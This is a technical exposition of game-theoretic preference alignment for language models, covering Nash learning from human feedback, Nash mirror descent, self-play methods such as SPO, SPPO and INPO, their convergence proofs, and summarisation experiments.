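IPO scores each response by its win rate against a fixed comparison policy, so the policy it produces can beat that opponent and still lose to others. In the three-annotator cycle, two-thirds majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose the comparison policy, which is also the reference policy, answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. C has the highest win rate against this policy, at 62%, and at τ = 0.01 IPO produces a policy that answers C almost every time. A policy that always answers B would beat this IPO policy two thirds of the time.

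Munos and colleagues propose looking for a policy that no other policy beats. They call this approach Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) and their algorithm for it Nash mirror descent (Nash-MD). Nash-MD trains against a pairwise preference model instead of a reward model.

### The preference game

Two players each submit a policy. Both policies answer the same prompt, and a randomly chosen annotator picks the better answer. The first player's payoff is the chance that the annotator picks the first policy's answer,

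P(π ≻ π') = E[P(y ≻ y')], with y sampled from π and y' from π',

and the second player's payoff is one minus this. The first player wants the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible:

π* = argmax over π of the minimum over π' of P(π ≻ π').

John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that such a game has a value v. The first player has a policy that achieves a payoff of at least v against any opponent, and the second player has one that limits the first player's payoff to at most v. Because the game is symmetric, the second player can also achieve a payoff of at least v, which limits the first player's to at most 1 − v. The two limits must be equal, so v = 1/2.

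Some policy therefore wins at least half the time against every other policy. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so they are at a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is symmetric because both players use the same policy.

A policy is an equilibrium if no single response beats it more than half the time, because an opponent's win rate is an average over the responses it gives. In the cycle above, a policy that answers A, B and C equally often wins half the time against each, so it is an equilibrium.

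If there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy always gives that response. Liu and colleagues show that when no two responses are tied, this is the only case in which the equilibrium policy gives a single response. Otherwise it randomises over at least three, because if it used only two, one would beat the other and therefore also beat any mixture of them.

The usual measure of how far a policy is from equilibrium is its exploitability, which is one half minus its win rate against its strongest opponent. In the cycle, always answering A has an exploitability of 1/6, because its win rate against always answering C is one third. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey, uses the duality gap, which in this game is twice the exploitability. Nobody can compute either number exactly for a language model, since that would require finding the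 strongest opponent among all possible policies. Experiments instead compare a few trained models with each other.

The idea predates its use in language models. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Dudík and colleagues, who called the solution a von Neumann winner in a 2015 paper on learning from pairwise comparisons. Voting theorists call it a maximal lottery.

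The payoff is an average over annotators, so it doesn't show how divided they are. A response that half the population loves and half detests can have the same win rate as one that everybody finds acceptable. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* and replace the average with a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight. In their experiments, this improved safety without significantly lowering the ordinary win rate.

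### Three types of annotator

Munos and colleagues illustrate the equilibrium with a population of three types. Each type has a firm preference in one pair of options and chooses at random in the other pairs.

| Type | Firm preference | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A over B | 1/3 − ε |
| 2 | B over C | 1/3 + ε/2 |
| 3 | C over A | 1/3 + ε/2 |

The population prefers A to B with probability 2/3 − ε/2, which is the share of Type 1 plus half the share of everyone else. By the same calculation, it prefers B to C, and C to A, with probability 2/3 + ε/4. For small ε, these majorities form a cycle.

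At an equilibrium that uses all three responses, an opponent must win exactly half the time with each of them. Let a, b and c be the amounts by which the majorities for A over B, B over C, and C over A exceed one half. An opponent who always answers A gains a whenever the policy answers B and loses c whenever it answers C, so the two must balance:

a · π(B) = c · π(C).

Similarly, an opponent who always answers B breaks even only if b · π(C) = a · π(A). The probabilities of A, B and C must therefore be in the ratio b : c : a, which means that each response appears in proportion to the margin between the other two. Here a = 1/6 − ε/2 and b = c = 1/6 + ε/4. These add up to 1/2, so doubling them gives the equilibrium:

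- A has probability 1/3 + ε/2.
- B has probability 1/3 + ε/2.
- C has probability 1/3 − ε.

At ε = 0.01, the policy answers A 33.8% of the time, B 33.8% and C 32.3%. Changing ε to −0.01 moves each probability by no more than two percentage points.

A reward model, by contrast, ranks responses by their average win rate if all pairs are equally common in the data. At ε = 0.01, B wins 50.4% of its comparisons with the other two responses and A wins 49.6%, so a policy that only maximises reward always answers B. At ε = −0.01, the figures swap and the policy always answers A.

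The comparison is somewhat unfair to RLHF because it leaves out the KL penalty. At ε = 0.01, the fitted rewards of A and B differ by only about 0.02. With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the responses equal probability, the RLHF optimum makes B only 1.2 times as likely as A. The jump appears only when the penalty is very weak.

### Is the mixture fair?

Munos and colleagues argue that a nearly even mixture reflects the diversity of preferences better than a single response does, since each type favours a different response. Liu and colleagues add that always giving the same response can suppress minority views, especially when a prompt asks for an opinion rather than a fact.

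But the mixture does not represent the three types in proportion to their numbers. When ε is positive, Type 1 is the rarest and its favourite is A, yet C loses probability. C is the favourite of Type 3, one of the two more common types. The equilibrium includes C because otherwise an opponent could win by always answering A. With fewer Type 1 annotators, A beats B by a smaller margin, so less C is needed.

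The mismatch becomes extreme at ε = −1/3, where Type 1 makes up two thirds of the population and the other types one sixth each. The equilibrium policy then outputs C two thirds of the time and A only one sixth of the time. Yet Type 1 annotators firmly prefer A to B and have no view about C, and A has the highest average win rate against the other two answers, at 62.5%. C still has the highest probability at equilibrium because it beats A, though only by 58% to 42%.

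Minorities also get no protection when one response has majority support. If A and B are the only options and 51% of annotators prefer A, the equilibrium always answers A. Liu and colleagues expect this to be rare, because they prove that the chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses. But like their theorem on cycles, this result concerns panels of a fixed size. For the whole population in their model, the equilibrium is the single response with the highest weight.

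Changing the payoff cannot fix this in general. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study payoffs that are functions of the preference probability in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*. They prove that no smooth function guarantees a unique equilibrium matching a target policy that reflects the diversity of preferences, even if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

The majorities determine the equilibrium probabilities, which are set so that no rival policy can win. Someone who wants each group to have its share of the answers needs a different rule. Randomising is at least defensible when the cycle comes from real differences in values, but if it comes from an AI judge's factual mistakes, the equilibrium policy will sometimes give wrong answers.

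### Adding the KL penalty

The preference model is most reliable on responses similar to those it learned from, so Munos and colleagues charge both players for moving away from the reference policy (they write μ for it). The payoff becomes

P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

Each player's payoff falls as their own policy moves further from the reference policy and rises as their opponent's does. The two payoffs still sum to one, and a more general minimax theorem again guarantees a symmetric equilibrium with value 1/2.

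Without the penalty there can be many equilibria. For example, if annotators are evenly split between two responses, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium. The penalised game has exactly one. Suppose π₁ and π₂ were both equilibria. No opponent π can bring the payoff P_τ(π₁ ≻ π) below 1/2, and playing π₁ against itself gives exactly 1/2. Since π₂ is also an equilibrium, playing it against π₁ gives 1/2 too, so both policies minimise the payoff. But P_τ(π₁ ≻ π) is a linear function of π plus a KL divergence, so it is strictly convex and has only one minimiser. Therefore π₁ and π₂ must be the same policy.

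For a fixed opponent, the best policy has the same exponential form as in RLHF and IPO. At equilibrium the opponent is the policy itself, which gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*) / τ).

This is the IPO solution with π* in place of the fixed comparison policy μ. Because π* appears on both sides, the formula is a condition that π* must satisfy and cannot be evaluated directly. Economists call this kind of solution a quantal response equilibrium.

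The two methods can differ only when there are at least three responses, because with two, changing the opponent makes no difference. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, A's win rate is 0.1 higher than B's against any mixture of the two. At τ = 0.1, with a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability, the log-odds of A are therefore 0.1/0.1 = 1, and both methods give A a probability of 73%.

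The same example shows that the penalty changes the guarantee. A policy that always answers A beats this equilibrium 52.7% of the time, but it does not count as better in the penalised game because it is further from the reference policy. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, object to this bias. They prove that, after an initial phase, another algorithm converges exponentially fast to an equilibrium of the original game if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. That condition is hard to meet for text, because most possible strings of words are gibberish.

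### Converging on average or in the last iterate

Training the policy against itself is a natural way to look for the equilibrium, but the policy can keep circling it without settling. In the cycle, a policy that mostly answers A learns to answer C, then B, then A again. Common game-solving algorithms can behave this way. The average of the policies over training still approaches the equilibrium, because the periods spent on A, B and C balance out.

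Researchers call this convergence on average. It is inconvenient for language models because using the average policy means storing many past versions of the model and picking one at random for each prompt. Fictitious play, a classic method from the 1950s, also needs the old versions during training, since each new policy is the best response to an equal mixture of all earlier ones. With last-iterate convergence, the final policy approaches the equilibrium, so developers can discard the earlier ones.

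### The Nash-MD update

Each step of Nash-MD starts by mixing the current policy π_t with the reference policy. With step size η, the mixture is

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ).

This is a geometric mixture, meaning that it averages log-probabilities instead of probabilities. The exponent ητ sets the weight of the reference policy.

The algorithm then looks for a policy that does well against the mixture while staying close to it:

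π_{t+1} = argmax over π of [ η · P(π ≻ m_t) − KL(π ‖ m_t) ].

The solution again has an exponential form:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ m_t)).

The table shows one step from a policy that mostly answers A, in the cycle with two-thirds majorities. The reference policy is uniform, and τ = 0.1 and η = 1 give it a weight of 0.1 in the mixture.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
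| Mixture | 0.576 | 0.309 | 0.115 |
| Win rate against the mixture | 0.532 | 0.423 | 0.545 |
| New policy | 0.594 | 0.286 | 0.120 |

C gains the most because it beats A, the commonest answer. B loses because it rarely beats A.

Ordinary mirror descent on the penalised game uses almost the same update. It also stays close to the mixture m_t, but calculates win rates against the current policy π_t. In the example, this would make C's win rate 0.550 instead of 0.545. The difference is small, but playing against the mixture leads to a simple convergence proof.

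### The convergence theorem

Munos and colleagues prove that with step size η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), the policy after T steps satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)),

where π* is the equilibrium of the penalised game. This is last-iterate convergence, because π_T is the final policy.

The proof tracks the distance KL(π* ‖ π_t) through one step. A standard inequality for mirror descent bounds the new distance:

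KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π* ‖ m_t) + η · [1/2 − P(π* ≻ m_t)] + 2η².

The 1/2 is the mixture's win rate against itself. The definition of the mixture gives a second inequality:

KL(π* ‖ m_t) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π* ‖ π_t) + ητ · [KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − KL(m_t ‖ π_ref)].

Substituting the second into the first combines the win rate and the two KL terms into the payoff of the penalised game:

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π* ‖ π_t) + η · [1/2 − P_τ(π* ≻ m_t)] + 2η².

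The middle term is never positive, because the equilibrium scores at least 1/2 against every opponent, including m_t. Dropping it leaves a bound on the distance that is multiplied by 1 − ητ at each step, with an added error of 2η². With the chosen step sizes, induction on t gives the theorem. The terms combine because the same mixture appears in the win rate and in the KL penalty. In ordinary mirror descent the win rate is against π_t, so this proof does not apply.

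At τ = 0.1 and T = 1,000, the bound is 8/(0.01 · 1,001) = 0.80. If training begins at the reference policy, the initial distance is at most 1/(2τ) = 5. A distance of 0.80 still allows the final policy to put 55% of its probability on responses that the equilibrium almost never gives. If annotators always preferred the equilibrium's usual responses to these, the equilibrium would beat the final policy about 78% of the time. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take 80,000 steps.

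The algorithm can do much better than the bound, which must also hold for far harder games. In the two-response example with a 60% majority, the first step has η = 10 and the mixture is entirely the reference policy. The update then gives A log-odds of 10 · (0.55 − 0.45) = 1, which is exactly the equilibrium value.

The bound's main advantage is that it does not depend on the number of possible responses or on how unlikely they are. Munos and colleagues cite another proof of last-iterate convergence, for the ordinary update, but the convergence speed in that proof depends on the smallest non-zero probability under the reference policy. For a long text, that probability is so close to zero that the guarantee has no practical value.

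Later work shows that the last iterate can converge without the mixture opponent. Tiapkin and colleagues prove this for a simple form of self-play when the KL penalty is strong enough, and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves it for mirror descent with a carefully chosen step size.

### Versions for neural networks

The exact update requires the win rate of every possible response, which is out of reach for a language model. Nash-MD-PG, where PG stands for policy gradient, estimates it from samples. For each prompt, the current policy writes a response y and the opponent writes a response y'. The preference model compares them, and the policy's parameters move in the direction

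∇ log π(y | x) · [ P(y ≻ y' | x) − 1/2 − τ · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) ].

If the bracketed term is positive, the update makes y more likely. Subtracting 1/2 makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. If people can judge new responses immediately, their choices can replace the preference model.

The opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, in which the reference policy has weight β. At β = 0 the policy plays against itself, and at β = 1 it learns a best response to the reference policy. Normalising the mixture exactly would require a sum over all possible responses, so Nash-MD-PG mixes the two policies' predictions one token at a time. For example, if only two tokens are possible, and the current policy gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the reference policy gives it 0.5, the mixture at β = 0.125 gives it 0.87. Mixing each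 token separately produces a different distribution over whole responses from the exact mixture, and Munos and colleagues leave the effect of this approximation to future work.

Another reason the theorem does not cover Nash-MD-PG is that it assumes a reference policy weight of 2/(t + 2), which falls from 1 at the start to 0.002 after 1,000 steps, while Nash-MD-PG keeps the weight β constant. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that if training settles, the policy is a best response to the mixture but generally not to itself, so it is generally not the equilibrium. The mixture is an equilibrium, but of a game with the stronger penalty τ/(1 − β). This penalty is 14% stronger at β = 0.125 and four times as strong at β = 0.75.

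The other version, Nash-EMA-PG, is inspired by fictitious play. Its opponent is a network whose parameters are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's past parameters, so developers need to store only one extra model. With a decay of 0.999, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 updates. Munos and colleagues treat averaging the parameters as a reasonable approximation to averaging the policies. The two differ because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters.

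### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested these algorithms on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with three billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. The preference model agreed with human choices about 78% of the time, and the reward model about 76%. A smaller model, fine-tuned on the summarisation data, was both the starting point and the reference policy.

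Each algorithm then ran for 10,000 steps. After trying several penalties, the researchers chose τ = 0.008 for the Nash methods and 0.05 for RLHF. These penalties are closer in strength than they look, because when two summaries are almost equally likely to be preferred, the difference in their rewards is about four times the corresponding difference in preference probability. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger Google model, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each comparison, so the margin of error is at most 2.3 percentage points.

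| Opponent in training | Weight β | Win rate against the fine-tuned model | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy (self-play) | 0 | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Mixture | 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Mixture | 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| Mixture | 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| Mixture | 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| Mixture | 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| Mixture | 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| Fine-tuned model (best response) | 1 | 94.3% | 14.8% |

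The policy with β = 0.125 beat all the others, including self-play, which it beat 59.2% of the time. The final Nash-EMA-PG policies did worse, winning 46.8% and 32.0% against RLHF with the two decay rates tested.

The results do not vary smoothly with β. The win rate against RLHF falls from 59.8% to 51.9% and then rises to 56.1%, which the theory does not predict. The margin of error covers the choice of prompts and summaries but not the randomness of training, so some of these differences may come from random variation between training runs.

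The policy with β = 1 was trained specifically to beat the fine-tuned model, yet it had the lowest win rate against that model. Munos and colleagues suggest that it learned to exploit the preference model. But it also did worst on its own training objective. With the smaller preference model as judge and the KL penalties included, it scored 93.3% against the fine-tuned model, while the policy with β = 0.125 scored 98.6%. A true best response would have the highest score by definition, so training had not found one. A possible reason is that a policy that already wins nearly every comparison gets little information about how to improve.

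Other results show signs of overfitting. Self-play scored 74.1% against RLHF on the same penalised measure, but the two were roughly equal when evaluated by PaLM 2. For β = 0.125, the scores were 76.9% on the penalised measure and 59.8% with PaLM 2. Some of the gap may come from the KL penalties, which only the penalised measure includes.

Munos and colleagues warn that the experiment does not show that any method is superior. The Nash methods used a preference model and RLHF used a reward model, so differences in quality between these models could affect the results. The team also did little tuning and used the same settings for all the Nash methods. They present the experiment as a demonstration that the approach can work with language models.

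Calandriello and colleagues, from the same laboratory, later tuned each method separately and trained it with three random seeds, this time on summarising news articles. Nash-MD-PG beat the RLHF baseline 72.9% of the time, and an online version of DPO, which trains on fresh responses labelled by the preference model, beat it 72.7% of the time. Online DPO does not generally aim for the equilibrium, so the advantage over RLHF probably does not come from the game-theoretic objective. The selection procedure also favoured the newer methods. For each of them, the researchers trained for up to 30,000 steps and picked the checkpoint that did best against the RLHF baseline, whereas they had chosen the baseline after 10,000 steps by its results against the fine-tuned model. Nash-MD-PG lost to online IPO, a form of self-play, which won 62.1% of their comparisons.

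## Self-play methods: SPO, online IPO and their successors

Nash-MD trains a policy against a mixture of itself and the reference policy. Self-play methods drop the mixture and train the policy against its own responses. Older algorithms for this kind of game train two players against each other. With language models, this requires keeping two large networks in memory and often makes training unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that training one player against itself is enough, and call their algorithm Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO).

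### One policy in both seats

Suppose two players start from the same policy and use the same learning rule. The game is symmetric because P(y ≻ y') = 1 − P(y' ≻ y), so both players face the same opponent with the same win rates and make the same update at every step. Their policies therefore stay identical, and a single policy can represent both players.

In practice, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, and a preference model or an annotator compares them. Each response's reward is the share of the others it beats, so a response that beats two of three others gets 0.67. The same response can get a lower reward once the policy's other responses improve.

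With exact win rates, SPO uses the multiplicative weights update, where η is the step size:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)).

The guarantee rests on regret. Over T rounds, the regret R_T is the number of extra wins that the best single response would have earned against the same sequence of opponents. A policy always wins half the time against itself, so its expected total is T/2, and no response y can have a total above T/2 + R_T. The win rate of y against the average policy π̄ is the average of its win rates against the individual policies, so

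P(y ≻ π̄) ≤ 1/2 + R_T / T.

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average policy approaches an equilibrium. For n responses and a well-chosen step size, the regret of multiplicative weights is at most √(T · ln n / 2). With three responses and 1,000 updates, the exploitability of the average policy is at most 0.023. Swamy and colleagues prove that when one response beats all the others by a clear margin, the error falls faster, roughly as 1/T instead of 1/√T.

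### Why the policies have to be averaged

The guarantee covers the average policy, but the current policy can behave very differently. For example, suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. The equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. The table below shows the results of applying the update with η = 2, starting from a policy that favours A. The last two columns give the strongest opponent's win rate against the current policy and against the average of all policies so far.

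| Updates | A | B | C | Strongest opponent vs current | Strongest opponent vs average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 63.4% | 63.6% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 73.6% | 57.4% |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 75.4% | 58.1% |
| 12 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 67.7% | 54.4% |

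In the first update, A's win rate is 0.5, B's is 0.375 and C's is 0.625, so C gains probability and B loses it. C then takes the lead because it beats A, B overtakes C, and after twelve updates A leads again. The policy has circled the equilibrium once and ended further from it than it began. The average policy is then 0.30 on A, 0.40 on B and 0.31 on C, much closer to the equilibrium of one third each.

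A smaller step size slows the drift but cannot reverse it. An equilibrium π* that uses every response wins exactly half the time against any policy, so one update changes the distance to it by

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π* ‖ π_t) = log Σ π_t(y) · exp(η · [P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2]).

The exponents average zero under π_t, and the exponential is convex, so the right-hand side is never negative. The current policy therefore cannot get closer to the equilibrium.

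A KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference policy, which can overcome the drift, but a weaker penalty requires smaller steps. In this example, with a uniform reference policy, a policy near the equilibrium spirals inwards if η is below about 2.1 at τ = 0.1, or below about 0.24 at τ = 0.01.

### SPO on simulated robots

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small games and simulated robots, not on language models. They compared it with a reward model they kept retraining during the run, a stronger baseline than the usual one trained once. Freezing the reward model partway through made the baseline consistently worse.

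In one experiment, three groups each ranked three options consistently, but their combined preferences formed a cycle. SPO found the equilibrium almost exactly for a range of group sizes, while a policy trained on a reward model always settled near a single option.

A second experiment used a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface, with preferences based on where the robot stopped. A position lost to any position in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice the position further from the centre won. By symmetry, the equilibrium spreads the stopping points evenly around a circle. During training the robot's stopping point swept around full circles, so the policies matched the equilibrium on average but not individually. The practical version of SPO returns whichever policy does best on validation data instead of the average. That choice makes sense when there is a best policy,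 but when preferences are cyclic, some other policy beats the one it returns.

When Swamy and colleagues flipped the labels on a random share of the comparisons, SPO matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out noise by pooling many comparisons, while SPO uses each comparison directly. The researchers suggest that a learned preference model might close the gap.

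SPO compared whole runs and learned more reliably than the reward-model method on a task that required a high total reward but a low reward in the last quarter of each run. The reward model scored each moment separately, which made it hard to express a condition on the whole run.

For the robots, SPO compared each new run with a stored queue of 10 to 100 earlier ones. With language models, different prompts can't share a queue because their responses are not comparable, so each prompt needs at least two fresh responses.

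### IPO on the policy's own responses

Calandriello and colleagues start from IPO and arrive at the same game. Their online IPO keeps the IPO loss but samples both responses from the current policy and uses a preference model to compare them. The gradient leaves out the policy's effect on which responses are sampled.

When the policy itself replaces the fixed comparison policy μ, the gradient is zero only at the equilibrium of the KL-penalised game. A method designed to improve on a fixed policy then has the same target as Nash-MD.

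Online IPO also follows the same average direction as self-play. Write f(y) for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) and s(y) for the gradient of log π(y), and let I be 1 if y beat y' and 0 otherwise. Up to a constant factor, the gradient of the loss is the average of

[f(y) − f(y') − I/τ] · [s(y) − s(y')].

The average of s over the policy's own responses is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one. The products f(y) · s(y') and f(y') · s(y) therefore average to zero. The remaining terms are proportional to

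−E[ s(y) · (P(y ≻ π) − τ · f(y)) ].

A step against this gradient increases the quantity "win rate against the current policy minus the KL penalty." Nash-MD-PG does the same on average when its opponent is the current policy. Unlike Nash-MD-PG, online IPO updates the probabilities of both responses in a pair, which can make the gradient less noisy.

These results show where training can stop but do not prove that it will reach that point, and they do not apply to online DPO. In the earlier two-response example, with a 60% majority for A and τ = 0.1, online IPO's fixed point gives A a probability of 73%, while DPO's optimum gives it 98%. With two responses, the methods share a fixed point only if annotators are evenly split.

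#### Adding a mixture opponent

IPO-MD samples both responses from a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies, the same mixture that Nash-MD-PG uses for its opponent. The reference policy has weight β in this mixture, so β = 0 gives online IPO and β = 1 gives IPO on responses from the reference policy. The two methods have the same fixed point for any β but approach it differently, because IPO-MD averages its updates over responses from the mixture, while Nash-MD-PG averages them over responses from the current policy.

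Calandriello and colleagues ran a news-summarisation experiment with a 770-million-parameter model. The preference model gave each pair a probability p, and the loss weighted the two possible outcomes by p and 1 − p instead of picking a winner. Online IPO beat IPO-MD in 51.5% of comparisons, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points across training seeds, so IPO-MD's mixture brought no measurable benefit. Both methods won about 60% of comparisons with online DPO and nearly 80% with reward-model RLHF.

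Online IPO and Nash-MD-PG have very similar targets, so online IPO's lead may come more from less noisy updates than from a different goal. Calandriello and colleagues conclude that online IPO and IPO-MD are closer to the equilibrium than the other methods. Beating a few other methods is weak evidence for this, because exploitability depends on the strongest possible opponent. Online IPO and online DPO performed similarly when the KL penalty coefficient τ was small, but online IPO's results fell much faster as τ grew.

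The symmetry argument requires both players to have the same task. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) adapts IPO-MD to a game where one model writes harmful prompts and the other must handle them safely. Because these roles conflict, the paper trains a separate model for each.

### SPPO and INPO: the update as a regression

Multiplicative weights, like Nash-MD's exact update, needs the win rate of every possible response and a normalising constant, so it cannot run directly on a language model. Two methods from 2024 turn each update into a regression on sampled responses.

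Yue Wu and colleagues' SPPO shares its full name, Self-Play Preference Optimization, with SPO. Taking logarithms of the multiplicative weights update gives

log(π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)) = η · P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t,

where Z_t is the normalising constant. SPPO estimates the win rate from a few responses per prompt, replaces log Z_t with η/2, and fits the new policy by minimising

[ log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − η · (P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2) ]²,

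where P̂ is the estimated win rate. At η = 2, a response that wins 75% of its comparisons has a target of 0.5, so its probability should rise by a factor of 1.65. The true log Z_t is never below η/2, because the policy's win rate against itself is one half. In the first update of the rock-paper-scissors example, it is 1.016 instead of 1. The approximation gets worse with larger steps.

Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), by Yuheng Zhang and colleagues, needs neither the estimate nor the approximation. It starts from the update for the penalised game. With m_t again standing for Nash-MD's mixture of the current and reference policies, the new policy should satisfy

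log(π(y) / m_t(y)) − log(π(y') / m_t(y')) = η · [P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)].

The normalising constants cancel in the difference. If both responses come from π_t, the argument behind IPO allows a single label to replace the two win rates, and the loss becomes

[ log(π(y_w) / m_t(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / m_t(y_l)) − η/2 ]².

INPO solves a series of IPO problems. Each round samples response pairs from the latest policy and updates the reference to the new mixture.

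*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with INPO for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 28.6% to 45.8% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and from 34.8% to 53.7% with GPT-4o mini. XPO, a version of online DPO with an exploration bonus, reached 40.8% and 47.1%, respectively.

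These gains provide little evidence about cyclic preferences. The training labels came from a reward model that scores each response separately, so they contained no cycles. INPO's advantage over XPO must come from something other than handling cycles, such as its loss, its moving reference or its choice of pairs.

### Getting the last policy to converge

SPO's guarantee requires averaging all the policies from training, which is impractical for large networks. In their survey, Cai and colleagues classify SPO and SPPO as methods that converge on average, and INPO as one whose final policy converges.

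#### Looking one step ahead

The policy circles the equilibrium because each update responds to an opponent that is about to change. The proximal-point method instead responds to the policy that the update will produce. The new policy π_{t+1} must maximise

η · [P(π ≻ π_{t+1}) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] − KL(π ‖ π_t)

over all policies π. Comparing its value at the maximum with its value at the penalised equilibrium π* gives

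(1 + ητ) · KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π* ‖ π_t) + η · [1/2 − P_τ(π* ≻ π_{t+1})].

The last term is never positive, because the equilibrium's penalised payoff is at least one half against any opponent. The distance therefore shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ητ at every step. At τ = 0.1 and η = 1, 66 steps reduce it from 5 to 0.01, whereas Nash-MD's bound takes 80,000 steps to reach 0.01. But π_{t+1} appears on both sides of its definition, so each step requires solving a smaller game.

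Extragradient methods approximate this with a trial step. They provisionally update the policy, measure win rates against the provisional policy, and then use those win rates to update the original policy. Mirror-prox is the version for probability distributions.

Optimistic multiplicative weights needs one win-rate measurement per update instead of two because it extrapolates from earlier measurements. If a response's win rate rose from 50% to 60% in the last round, the next update treats it as 70%. In the rock-paper-scissors example with η = 1, an ordinary update near the equilibrium increases the distance to the equilibrium by about 4%, while an optimistic update reduces that distance by about 5%.

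Magnetic preference optimization (MPO) adds a pull towards an anchor policy, which makes the final policy converge. It periodically moves the anchor to the current policy so that the pull does not bias the result.

#### Rates and requirements

The table compares guarantees for the final policy. Here δ is the target duality gap, which is twice the exploitability. Chen and colleagues analyse optimistic multiplicative weights and also give the rates for MPO and extragradient preference optimization (EGPO).

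| Method | Main assumption | Rate | What each update must sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | KL penalty | Distance at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T steps | Opponents from the mixture with the reference policy |
| MPO | Penalty towards an anchor policy | About 1/δ² steps | Opponents from the current policy, for an inner training loop |
| EGPO | KL penalty | About 1/δ steps | Opponents from the current and the trial policy |
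| Proximal point | KL penalty and exact updates | Distance shrinks by a factor of 1 + ητ per step | Opponents from the next policy, found by an inner loop |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Some equilibrium uses every response | About log(1/δ) steps after an initial phase | Opponents from the latest trial policy, with earlier win rates reused |

For a gap δ of 0.01, the terms 1/δ², 1/δ and log(1/δ) are 10,000, 100 and 4.6, but the constants can matter far more. In the bound by Chen and colleagues, the length of the initial phase can grow as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. With 1,000 responses, ε is at most 0.001, so that factor alone is at least 10¹⁸. They say the bound is not tight, but they also cite a proof that the last policy can converge arbitrarily slowly for a class of algorithms that includes theirs, even when each player has only two options.

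Chen and colleagues ran experiments on randomly generated preference tables with 10 responses, or 100 when a neural network represented the policy. On the small tables, optimistic multiplicative weights converged at the predicted exponential rate, while methods with a KL penalty stopped improving at a level set by the penalty. SPPO and MPO failed to converge, perhaps because they were limited to ten gradient steps per inner loop.

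The neural version draws pairs uniformly from all possible responses, which is easy with 100 responses but useless for text, where almost every string of words is nonsense. Chen and colleagues had too little computing power to test the method on a language model.

### Responses that self-play never samples

Convergence proofs usually assume known win rates, but a model in training learns only about responses that it actually writes. Nan and colleagues construct a game in which INPO, sampling n responses per round, stays a fixed distance from equilibrium for T rounds with probability at least 1 − ε, as long as

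4n(T + 1) ≤ ε · e^(1/(4τ)).

At τ = 0.1 the exponential is only 12, so the bound hardly restricts anything. At τ = 0.01 it is about 7 × 10¹⁰. Self-play has difficulty with a good response that the reference policy almost never gives. The equilibrium can multiply a response's odds by as much as e^(1/τ), so a weak penalty lets such a response become common at equilibrium. But self-play can raise its probability only after sampling it, which may never happen.

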